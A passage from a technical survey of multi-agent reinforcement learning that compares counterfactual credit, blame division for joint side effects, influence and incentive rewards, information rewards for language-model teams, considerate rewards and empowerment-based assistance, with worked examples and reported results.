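Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use a simpler comparison in a team of two. A "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Solver also answers the question alone, and the Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's solo score. The Thinker therefore gets no credit for a problem that the Solver would have solved anyway. This is a difference reward in which the Solver's policy stays fixed but its answer can change when the Thinker is removed. Removing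 the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward combines the team and solo results.

With one training algorithm, this credit raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points over shared credit for all four models tested. Results on other problems were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, one model improved from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a second algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 using this credit and 87.0% using shared credit. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The method also had the advantage of extra computation for the solo answers.

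Removing the Thinker's message measures whether having any message helped, while replacing it measures whether that message was better than another. Chen and colleagues show that removal shifts the credit for every message the Thinker could have written at that point by the same amount, and more runs don't reduce the shift. The Thinker can therefore still learn which messages are better, but its credit may not be comparable with another agent's.

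### Blame for side effects that robots cause together

Rustagi and Saisubramanian developed RECON, a method for joint side effects such as the blocked corridor. Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then calculates a penalty for the combined side effects of all the plans. If the penalty is above a set tolerance, RECON divides it among the robots, and each robot plans again with its share.

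A robot's share depends on how far it could have reduced the penalty. To estimate this, the program considers "counterfactual neighbours" of the actual situation. These differ only in features that cause the side effect and that the robot controls. If the robot is in the corridor with a large shelf, one neighbour has it in the same place with a small shelf. The program ignores neighbours that the robots could never reach. It then calculates

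bᵢ = ½ × (R_max + ε + R − Rᵢ)

Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ)

Here Bᵢ is robot i's share of the blame, R is the joint penalty, Rᵢ is the lowest penalty among robot i's neighbours, R_max is the highest possible joint penalty, and m is the number of robots. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose the joint penalty is 6 and the maximum, R_max, is 10. Robot A could have reduced the penalty to 2, while B could not have reduced it. Then b is 7 for A and 5 for B, so A's share of the penalty is 3.5 and B's is 2.5. Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe the blame as proportional to a robot's ability to reduce the harm, but R_max makes the shares more equal than that. In a team of 25 where only A could have helped, A's share would be 0.33 points and each other robot's would be 0.24.

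R_max has an advantage when no robot could have prevented the harm alone. If three shelves block the corridor and removing any one of them would not clear it, R_max gives each robot a third of the blame instead of none.

When the robots plan again, each considers only actions that are best for its own task, or within an allowed loss of the best, and chooses those with the lowest penalty. A robot will not give up a delivery to keep the corridor clear, so some side effects may remain. Because its penalty depends only on its own situation, it may avoid the corridor even when no other robot is there.

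The new plans can create joint situations that the first round of blame did not cover. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also trained a model to predict each robot's penalty in new situations. One version added the counterfactual neighbours to the training examples.

The simulated teams were robots carrying chemical samples past coral, cooks carrying food past rubbish bins, and warehouse robots carrying shelves. When half of the robots in each team replanned, RECON and its extensions reduced side effects more than difference rewards or a "considerate" reward for protecting others. With 100 robots, the basic method took 4 minutes for the coral task, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen.

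Two small wheeled robots also performed a version of the coral task. When the robots considered only their deliveries, 40.3% of the situations they encountered were harmful. This fell to 38.9% with difference rewards and 10.3% with the version of RECON that learned from counterfactual neighbours, and rose to 46.8% with considerate rewards. The map made some harm unavoidable. RECON's reduction is large, but a test with two robots can't show how well it divides blame in a large physical team.

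In an earlier paper, *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues learn Q-values for the joint actions of each group of robots that can cause a side effect together, instead of dividing the penalty among individual robots. The robots then exchange messages to choose a combination of actions. Two robots can therefore arrange for one to enter the corridor while the other waits, which separate penalties cannot represent.

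Choudhury and colleagues compared this kind of coordination with splitting each group's penalty equally. In a task where six robots made noise by pushing boxes at the same time, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects and equal splitting about 50%. In another six-robot comparison, the coordinated robots used 2.6% of the loss in task performance that the designers allowed, while robots with equal penalties used 9.5%. The largest reduction in side effects was 90%, with seven robots, but they used 36% of the allowed loss. The designer has to specify which robots can cause harm together. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also argue that this kind of coordination takes too much computation in large teams.

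### Where the penalty comes from

RECON's monitor needs the penalty for every joint situation before it can divide any blame. Rustagi and Saisubramanian suggest that a designer could supply these penalties or that the monitor could learn them from human feedback. They wrote the penalty formula themselves for their simulations, so they did not test learning from feedback.

Choudhury and colleagues learned the penalty by having a person approve or reject joint actions and using a classifier to predict the penalty for actions the person had not judged. In the box-pushing task, asking about randomly chosen actions worked better than asking about recordings of the robots at work, because the recordings covered too few situations. Recordings of good teamwork had a similar problem in the earlier experiments with preferences. With enough random questions, the results were close to those with perfect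 knowledge of the penalty. In a painting task, both ways of asking eventually halved the side effects. The method assumes that the person makes no mistakes and that side effects appear immediately.

Learning the penalty for RECON would probably be harder, because the method also needs penalties for situations that did not happen. If A carried a large shelf in every recording, nobody has judged the outcome with a small one, so A's blame depends on the model's estimate. Approval and rejection also give little information about severity. If people reject a corridor with two large shelves and one with three, and both get the same penalty, the model can't learn whether the third shelf made matters worse. If evaluators can't see the workers waiting outside, there may be no penalty to divide.

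RECON also assumes that no robot affects another's progress on its task. This is reasonable when the robots' only side effect is blocking a corridor that people use, but it excludes the shared-tool case, where A's choice changes what B can do.

Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a related problem, in which the program is unsure how the agents behave, and suggest that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. The rule follows the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their experiments, methods that assigned more total blame were usually less robust to such uncertainty. A monitor with a learned penalty could be cautious in the same way, but robots would then have less reason to prevent harms that the monitor was unsure about.

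## Rewards for changing other agents' behaviour

Credit and blame depend on results, so an agent has to discover which of its effects on teammates improved the results. A designer can instead reward the agent directly for changing what its teammates do. The agent then gets feedback sooner, but the designer has to specify which changes to reward.

### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward whenever another agent acted differently because of what they had done. If A takes action a, its influence on B is

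influence = Σ_b p(b | a) × ln[p(b | a) / p(b)]

Here p(b | a) is the probability that B takes action b after A's actual action, and p(b) is that probability averaged over every action A could have taken, weighted by how often A takes each one. The influence is zero when A's action doesn't change B's probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The training program calculates it by substituting other actions for A's and working out how B would have responded. It then adds the influence, multiplied by a weight β, to A's ordinary reward.

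Suppose robot A is equally likely to keep or return the shared tool. B uses the shared tool whenever it can and the hand tool otherwise, so it uses each half the time. Once A has acted, B picks one tool with probability 1, so A's influence is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The reward measures only how much A changes B's behaviour, so it is the same whether A keeps the tool or returns it, even though B scores 2 in one case and 5 in the other.

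The influence reward is larger for rarer actions. Jaques and colleagues showed that its average equals the mutual information between the agents' actions, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. An agent that always does the same thing therefore earns no influence reward. With β = 1, robot A would settle on keeping the tool 88% of the time. Keeping it would then earn 0.13 in influence and returning it 2.13, and the difference equals the 2 points of work that A loses by returning it. A would sometimes return the tool because rare actions earn more influence reward, and it would do so just as often if getting the tool back were bad for B.

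Even so, the reward worked well in the two games Jaques and colleagues tested, each with five agents that earned a point for every apple they collected. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking depletes the orchard. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In both games, agents with the influence reward collected more in total than ordinary learners, and they beat the best earlier totals of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. The method that produced those earlier totals let agents see one another's rewards, which the influence reward does not require.

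One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its neighbours could then tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. In a separate test, one agent was shut in a box and another could let it out or go on eating apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. Releasing the other agent changed its behaviour a great deal, but locking it in would presumably have too.

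Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that this is not a problem when the influence comes only through messages, because a listener trained on its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. In their second experiment, agents sent each other symbols, and the agents most influenced by others tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, it was calculated across runs with different training settings, and good settings could have improved both listening and apple picking.

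The argument also requires listeners to keep learning and to meet the same speaker repeatedly, so that a liar loses its influence. Jaques and colleagues themselves note the need for repeated encounters. The language models that adopted a teammate's wrong answers in Gong and colleagues' experiments had no such chance to learn.

Calculating influence originally required access to the other agents' policies. In a third experiment, each agent instead learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to estimate its own influence. These agents also collected more than ordinary learners. An agent earned the reward only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions about agents out of view were less reliable. This restriction could encourage agents to stay close together.

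Recent work has trained language models to influence one another in games where players have secret roles. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), rewarding models only for winning gave unstable results. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. When the reward specified whose votes or approval to gain, the models learned to gain them. But some players in these games win by misleading the rest, so a reward for influencing votes can encourage deception as well as honest persuasion.

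*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also criticises the original influence reward for ignoring whether the change in behaviour benefits anyone. One remedy is to multiply the influence by the other agent's reward, as *PIMAEX* (2025) does in one part of its formula. If A keeps and returns the tool equally often, it then earns 0.69 × 5 = 3.5 for returning it and 0.69 × 2 = 1.4 for keeping it. With A's own scores added, returning the tool earns slightly more than keeping it, 5.5 compared with 5.4.

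In *Disentangling Interaction using Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rother, Weisswange and Peters score an action by how much it changes the return another agent can expect, rather than by its influence. If B expected 3.5 points beforehand, returning the tool would earn A +1.5 and keeping it −1.5. The agent needs to know what the other agent is trying to do, and in their experiments it was given this information.

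### Anticipating a teammate's learning

The influence reward concerns what B does next, but B may also learn from A's behaviour, as when it starts to hoard the tool. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a 2018 method, improves A's policy against the policy B will have after its next learning step, rather than B's current one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat in this game, whereas ordinary learners end up betraying each other.

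According to Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, LOLA requires knowledge of how the other agent learns, its calculations are noisy, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Later methods avoid these problems by letting the other agent learn over several games and updating the "shaper", the agent trying to steer it, only at the end. The shaper then learns from its total score, which includes the effects of the other agent's learning.

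In the workshop, what the shaper learns depends on how often it updates. If A keeps the tool, it is ahead after five shifts but behind after ten, once B has learned to hoard. A shaper that updated every five shifts would learn to keep the tool, while one that updated every ten would learn to share.

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, using the small model Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters. The shaper played five games of 20 rounds before each update, with a running count of past outcomes in its prompt, while its partner updated after every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other competitive games, the shaper steered its partner into exploitable habits. In two cooperative games, including one where players must trust each other to hunt a stag, shaping led to better results for both players. The shaper maximised its own score in both kinds of game,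 so whether its partner gained depended on the game.

### Paying another agent

An agent can also influence a teammate's learning by giving it reward. If robot A returns the tool, A loses 2 points and B gains 3. Both would therefore be better off if B gave A between 2 and 3 points for returning it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, developed a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in which agents learn what to pay for. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate network that sees the other agents' actions and decides how much reward to give them. Training repeats four steps:

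1. The agents play a game, and each giver rewards the others for what they do.
2. Each recipient adds these payments to its own reward and updates its policy.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its payments to raise its own score in the second game, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

In the last step, the giver has to work out how a different payment would have changed its later score. The recipient's learning rule is a formula that contains the payment, so the program can differentiate through it:

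effect of payment on giver's score = (effect of payment on recipient's new policy) × (effect of that policy on giver's score)

Suppose B offers A 2 points for returning the tool, which makes A indifferent, and A returns it half the time. If A has a simple policy with one adjustable number and a learning rate of 1, offering 0.1 points more would raise its probability of returning the tool from 50% to 50.6% after one update. This would raise B's expected score by about 0.02, but B would give A an extra 0.05 points on average. If the points B gives away were fully subtracted from its score, B would reduce its offer, even though a higher one would leave it better off over many updates. Yang and colleagues can give this subtraction less weight, and they list as an open problem that it may push offers to zero before their benefit shows.

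LIO was tested in a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent has to pull a lever, at a cost of 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners never cooperated. Agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action cooperated only some of the time, because the benefit of giving a reward appears only in later games and ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same game. LIO agents came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two players and 8 in a version with three.

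In a two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Their combined score approached that of two agents trained centrally to maximise it. Later in training, the apple collector also began to reward cleaning attempts that missed the waste.

However, the agents giving rewards were not trying to help the team. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but when they paired one with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. The pair's total reward was about −3, compared with −2 when both cooperate.

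Payments also need to adjust when the task's rewards change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that methods with fixed payments can stop working after such a change, even if cooperation is still worthwhile. If every score in the workshop doubled, A would lose 4 points by returning the tool, so a payment of 2.5 would no longer persuade it. LIO learns its payments, but the designer sets their maximum by hand, which could cause the same problem. Altmann and colleagues' agents exchange differences in reward instead of fixed amounts.

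### When the payments stop

Once a recipient has formed a habit, the giver can save money by no longer paying for it. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, tested whether recipients could end up worse off than if they had refused the payments from the start. The measure of exploitation was

exploitation = max(0, score when learning independently − score with incentives)

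where the second score includes the payments an agent receives.

The standard Escape Room doesn't reveal this kind of exploitation. Independent learners both go to the closed door and lose a point each, so an agent that loses a point by pulling the lever without an incentive reward is no worse off. Chelărescu therefore cut the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stayed where they were and scored 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever and kept doing so after the incentive rewards had stopped. Its score fell below zero, while the other agent got the whole reward for leaving.

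This was a demanding test of fairness because the lever costs 1 point and the door earns 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves both agents better off than staying put. The result also depends on the unpaid agent keeping its habit. An agent that explored enough should discover that staying put is better, but LIO agents explore less as training goes on.

Chelărescu then gave agents an action for rejecting reward transfers. This ended the exploitation, but it also ended the cooperation, and both agents stayed where they were. Transfers can also leave the giver much worse off, even when they raise the pair's total score. In Cleanup, the apple collector gave away so much reward that it finished with −60, while the cleaner got +100. Independent learners scored about 5 each.

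Exploitation doesn't always show in the team's score. If B rewarded A for returning the tool and later stopped, but A continued to return it, A would score 2 instead of the 4 it could get by keeping the tool. The team total would still be 7, the highest possible.

### Guiding one agent to move the team

A designer who wants to change a whole team's behaviour may not need to reward every agent. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give one agent an additional goal and rely on its teammates to adapt.

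They plan this with a causal diagram called a multi-agent influence diagram. Squares represent decisions, circles represent chance events and information, diamonds represent the agents' rewards, and arrows show what affects what. They then derive a simpler graph that contains only the decisions. An arrow from agent A's decision to agent B's means that B has to know A's policy to choose its own best policy.

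Suppose robots A and B are at the entrance to a narrow corridor, and the team does equally well whichever goes first. Each robot's best choice depends on the other's policy, so the dependence is circular. If the robots learn separately, both may enter or both may wait. The designer can remove this circular dependence by giving A the additional goal of going first. A then no longer has to work out what B will do, and B can learn to wait, although B will always go second.

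The guided agent trains on the team's reward plus a reward for its additional goal. An extra network receives the agent's observations and a measure of progress on that goal, and sends a signal to the part of the agent that evaluates actions. The additional goal is meant to select one of several equally good ways of working together, and must not conflict with the team's task.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with three agents in Spread, the landmark game from the earlier preference experiments. One agent received extra reward for approaching a particular landmark, or the landmark farthest from its teammates. The researchers also tested the method in two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and communicate through a limited number of hints. Experienced players rely on conventions, such as warning a partner who holds a five,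 because there is only one five of each colour. The guided agent received extra reward for following a convention.

In both games, agents that learned separately did about as well with this guidance as agents trained centrally. When Liu and colleagues applied the guidance to every agent, the team did about as well on the main task but often failed to reach the additional goal. Without the extra network, the guided agent still met the additional goal, but the team did worse on the main task.

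These are small teams, and guiding one player in a two-player game means guiding half the team. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the method would work in the large systems it is intended for, such as traffic at a busy junction. Liu and colleagues chose the guided agent by hand and left the question of whom to guide for later work, though they suggest that measuring each agent's empowerment might help. The designer also has to know the causal structure in advance, which is difficult if nobody knows how teammates will respond.

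### Rewarding useful information

When agents influence one another by talking, a designer can reward messages for making listeners' beliefs more accurate. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models in an artificial task. A table rates four options as −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. The team's two to four agents each see only part of the table, so they have to exchange ratings.

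A program calculates the probability that each agent should give to the correct option, based on its part of the table and the messages it has received. It then adds up how surprising the correct answer would be to each agent:

team surprisal = −Σᵢ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

A message earns reward for reducing the listeners' total surprisal at the correct option. If it raises the probability of that option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each one's surprisal falls by one bit, so the message is worth two bits. Unlike the influence reward, this value depends on the direction of the change. A message that lowered the probability from 1/2 to 1/4 for both listeners would be worth −2 bits.

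A made-up statement that happens to be true could also move listeners towards the right answer. A statement therefore earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker has evidence for it, and making up ratings is penalised. Repeating something that everyone knows earns nothing, and every statement carries a small penalty. Chen and colleagues also reward questions according to how much a truthful answer would help, and reward agents for applying what they have learned to their own choices and calculations.

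A true statement can mislead for a while, for instance if the best option has one poor rating and a listener hears about that rating first. Chen and colleagues never give a negative reward for a statement that the speaker's evidence supports, because agents might otherwise withhold bad news. An agent with its own aim could exploit this by choosing facts that mislead, with almost no penalty.

Three small models were trained, then tested on seven collaboration tasks, including piecing together facts from separate documents and solving mathematics problems in conversation. The table shows the sum of the seven scores, out of 700.

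| Model | Before training | Trained on the team's result | Trained with information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 334.9 | 357.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.0 | 211.1 | 235.9 |

All three models improved on all seven tasks, though some gains were tiny. They also shared more of their private information. On one task, Qwen3-8B disclosed 74.3% of its private facts, up from 68.5%. Across three of the tasks, agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%. Repetition and a broader measure of withholding information did not improve.

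The training may also make agents too trusting. The program that scores a listener's choice treats the ratings the listener has received as true unless they contradict the listener's own part of the table, so a listener can earn reward for believing a false report. On a benchmark that tests models under pressure from their peers, the trained models gained only 0.6 to 3.3 points. Testing them with a teammate that lies would be useful.

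Chen and colleagues can calculate these rewards because they know the whole table and what each agent has seen. In most real discussions nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. People could judge whether a message was useful, but they would need to know what its recipients already knew.

### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | What earns reward | Whose interests count | How it could be exploited |
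|---|---|---|---|
| Influence reward | Any change in what others do | The influencing agent's, through its ordinary reward | Obstructing or misleading teammates |
| Learned payments | A higher score for the giver after the recipient learns | The giver's | Ending payments once the recipient has formed a habit |
| Guidance for one agent | An additional goal as well as the team's task | The team's and those of whoever sets the goal | Choosing a goal that always favours the same agent |
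| Information rewards | True, supported statements that help listeners find the answer | Those of everyone who wants the right answer | Selecting misleading facts, or lying to trusting listeners |

The influence reward requires the least knowledge of what anyone wants, so it can't distinguish help from harm. Payments show something about B's interests without an evaluator, because B will pay for the tool only if getting it back is worth the price. This works only if B can pay and notices what A did.

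People waiting outside a blocked corridor can't reward the robots, and they gain nothing from a more accurate discussion between the robots. A designer could also give one robot the goal of keeping the corridor clear, but Liu and colleagues' method allows this only if the added goal doesn't interfere with the deliveries.

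## Rewards that count other agents' welfare and freedom to act

A designer can try to protect teammates and bystanders by making an agent's reward depend on their welfare. This requires an estimate of what they want. Without one, the designer can instead reward the agent for leaving others able to do many different things.

### Adding a share of others' results

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the factory key, built a considerate reward for an agent that finishes its work before others start theirs. The agent earns its ordinary reward, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes, it also receives

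α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

Each value function V measures how valuable the final state is to someone who acts afterwards. Because the correct value functions are unknown, the agent averages over several, weighting each by its probability P(V). The functions can belong to different people or be different guesses about one person.

In the workshop, suppose α₁ is 1 and B uses the hand tool when the shared one is missing. Returning the shared tool is then worth 2 + 5α₂ to A, and keeping it is worth 4 + 2α₂, so A returns it if α₂ is above 2/3. If B would wait instead of using the hand tool, it would lose 6 points rather than 3 when A keeps the shared one, and A would return it if α₂ is above 1/3. When both weights are 1, A's reward is the team total.

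The average can hide a rare disaster, so a worst-case version uses the lowest value that any of the possible value functions gives. A third version caps each value at its level before the agent started, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. The table compares the versions when A thinks there is a 75% chance that B has a hand tool and a 25% chance that B would have to wait.

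| Version | B's weight must exceed |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.53 |
| Worst case | 0.33 |
| No worse than before, tool on the rack at the start | 0.53 |
| No worse than before, tool already missing at the start | No weight is enough |

In the last row, B starts without the tool, so A can keep it without making B worse off than before, which is the baseline problem again. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also warn that an agent with this reward might still do harm and then do just enough good to make up for it.

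In an example comparing the three versions, several agents each wanted to play with a doll and had to walk to it. With the average version, the first agent left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it chose the place that was best for whoever had furthest to walk. With the no-worse-than-before version, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one of the others.

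Because the extra reward comes only at the end, an agent that expects it to be negative may put off finishing. The researchers proved that this cannot happen if every step carries a penalty, later rewards are not discounted and the agent is able to finish, because the total penalty for stalling forever would then outweigh any negative reward at the end.

When agents work at the same time, the considerate agent instead receives a share of the others' expected rewards at every step. In the experiment with the key, the first agent lost 1 point by returning the key and saved the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 (about 0.011) was enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, losing 8 more points itself and saving the second agent 8.

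A large weight can also make agents waste effort. In a version where the agents worked one after the other, a very considerate agent lost 12 points by carrying extra wood to the factory for the next agent, which could have fetched it and lost no more than that. The combined score was highest at a moderate weight.

All these versions assume that the other agents follow fixed policies. The calculation can account for B switching to the hand tool if B's policy already includes that, but not for B learning to hoard.

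### Choosing the weights and estimating the values

The same researchers discuss whose interests should count for how much in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024). In one example, an AI agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and they lose a point for each step. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if somebody walks on her flowers. The agent always gives Bob the same weight as itself, but the weight it gives Alice varies. It walks through the garden if it gives her no weight and goes around if it gives her a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too.

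A designer could choose the weights by a fairness rule, such as counting only the person who would be worst off or giving more weight to people with lower expected returns. Alamdari and colleagues also suggest that a group's members could vote on the weights. Somebody still has to choose the rule, and an agent trained with a negative weight would learn to do harm.

The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of each person's scores. In the earlier example, a careless evaluator made B's loss look like 1.5 points instead of 3. With that estimate, A would return the tool only if B's weight were above 1.33, so an apparently fair weight of 1 would not protect B.

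Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest obtaining realistic value functions by watching the environment, running simulations or asking many people, but they did not study how to do this. Asking people could follow the method from the earlier preference experiments. After A's shift, people would compare two states of the workshop, or two clips of B's next shift, and say which was better for B. The clips would have to start with the workshop as A left it and run long enough to show B looking for the tool.

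Comparisons reveal only differences between one person's outcomes. These differences are enough to rank outcomes with the average version and with the no-worse-than-before version, which needs only the change from the start. When the worst-case version covers several people, it requires knowing who is worst off, which can't be learned from any number of separate comparisons by B and C.

### Judging others by one's own experience

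An agent that has no feedback about others could assume that they are like itself. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, based a method on the golden rule of treating others as one would like to be treated. The agent first learns ordinary Q-values from its own rewards. It then imagines swapping places with the other agent, and uses its own Q-values to estimate how good the other's position is. A second network learns a mixture of the two:

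target = β × own value + (1 − β) × own estimate of the value in the other's place

Here β is selfishness. At 1 the agent considers only itself, and at 0.5 it gives both positions equal weight.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned a point for every step it survived. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which removed the only danger in the room and helped them survive. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. They had learned that collisions were bad for themselves and applied this to the cat, without being told that harming it was bad.

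In another test, a robot and a simulated person collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them took was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would score 5.4, while a split of five and four would give the two a combined 7.4. Robots with β = 0.5 produced the most equal division. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the person.

The method fails when other agents want different things. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. In the workshop, if A couldn't use the hand tool, it would overestimate how much B loses by switching to it. The experiments also gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly for it, so that the robot can learn where its assumption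 is wrong. This would reintroduce feedback, but only where the two agents differ.

### Helping people without guessing their goals

Another approach protects what others can do, without estimating how much they value each thing. Alamdari and colleagues describe a reward for leaving other people able to start the tasks they may want to do next. Suppose B is equally likely to need any of three skills, one of which requires the shared tool. If A keeps the tool, the chance that B can start its task falls by a third. A gives up 2 points by returning the tool, so it would return it if the weight on this chance were above 6, since a third of 6 is 2.

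This still requires a list of skills. Empowerment doesn't, because it measures how much control someone has over what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state afterwards, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. The first term is large when many different states could follow. The second term subtracts the uncertainty about S′ that remains once the actions are known, which comes from chance or from other agents. If B can reliably make any of four parts, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the hand tool it can make only two, which gives 1 bit. If a machine produced one of the four parts at random regardless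 of what B did, B's empowerment would be zero.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to raise a person's empowerment rather than infer the person's goal, because the inference can be wrong. In one example, a robot controls four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers the goal might guess wrong and open only door B. A robot that raises empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not raise empowerment further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

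They also simulated a person in the middle of a grid, trapped by four blocks that only the assistant could move. The table shows how often the person reached the goal.

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, treating every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
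| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred the goal sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither made progress. Raising the person's empowerment avoided this but took longer, so inference is the better method when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

Calculating empowerment requires knowing the person's possible actions and simulating their results. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used a simpler measure called choice. In its most basic form, choice is the number of states another agent can reach within a set number of steps. An assistant can learn to estimate it by watching that agent. In the paper's tests, assistants that maximised choice sometimes did as well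 as assistants trained on the other agent's actual reward, but the researchers also found cases where more choice did not lead to the best result.

The method of estimating empowerment matters a lot in more complicated tasks. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measured "effective empowerment", the influence of a person's actions under the policy they actually follow. They trained a network to estimate it and tested assistants in Overcooked with a simulated human cook. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and only 5 with one that used Du and colleagues' faster approximation, which measures how widely the person's final states vary.

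Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, but most people never want most of the things they could do.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a programming assistant. When the next piece of code is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the program. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. The training program cuts existing code at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of what follows. It then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, which was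 1/16 in the user study. At that threshold, if each piece of text had a probability of 0.9, the continuation would stop after 26 pieces.

The training needed no ratings from people. Eighteen programmers tried both the trained assistant and an untrained version of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, that was limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they preferred the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1% of them rather than 6.2%. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted. But the trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long, and the study did not include an assistant trained only to write less, so it's unclear how much the choice of stopping points contributed. Ellis and colleagues did include such assistants in simulations, where their method did better.

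### When helping one person traps another

Each of these assistants had only one person to help. In a home or a hospital there are usually other people around, and an assistant that raises one person's empowerment can lower someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied this in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, using an assistant, a user it tries to help, and a bystander. They have since revised the paper and renamed it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

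The revised paper defines disempowerment by comparison with a reference assistant:

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

J_B is the bystander's expected empowerment over a run. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander, relative to the reference, if D_B is above zero. The result depends on the choice of reference, which in the original experiments was an assistant that acted at random.

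The paper then proves when this must happen. A "local tradeoff" is an action that, compared with an alternative, raises the user's empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does, by a total of η over the run. Suppose also that all the other differences between the assistants give the bystander back at most ε. Then

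D_B ≥ η × δ_B − ε

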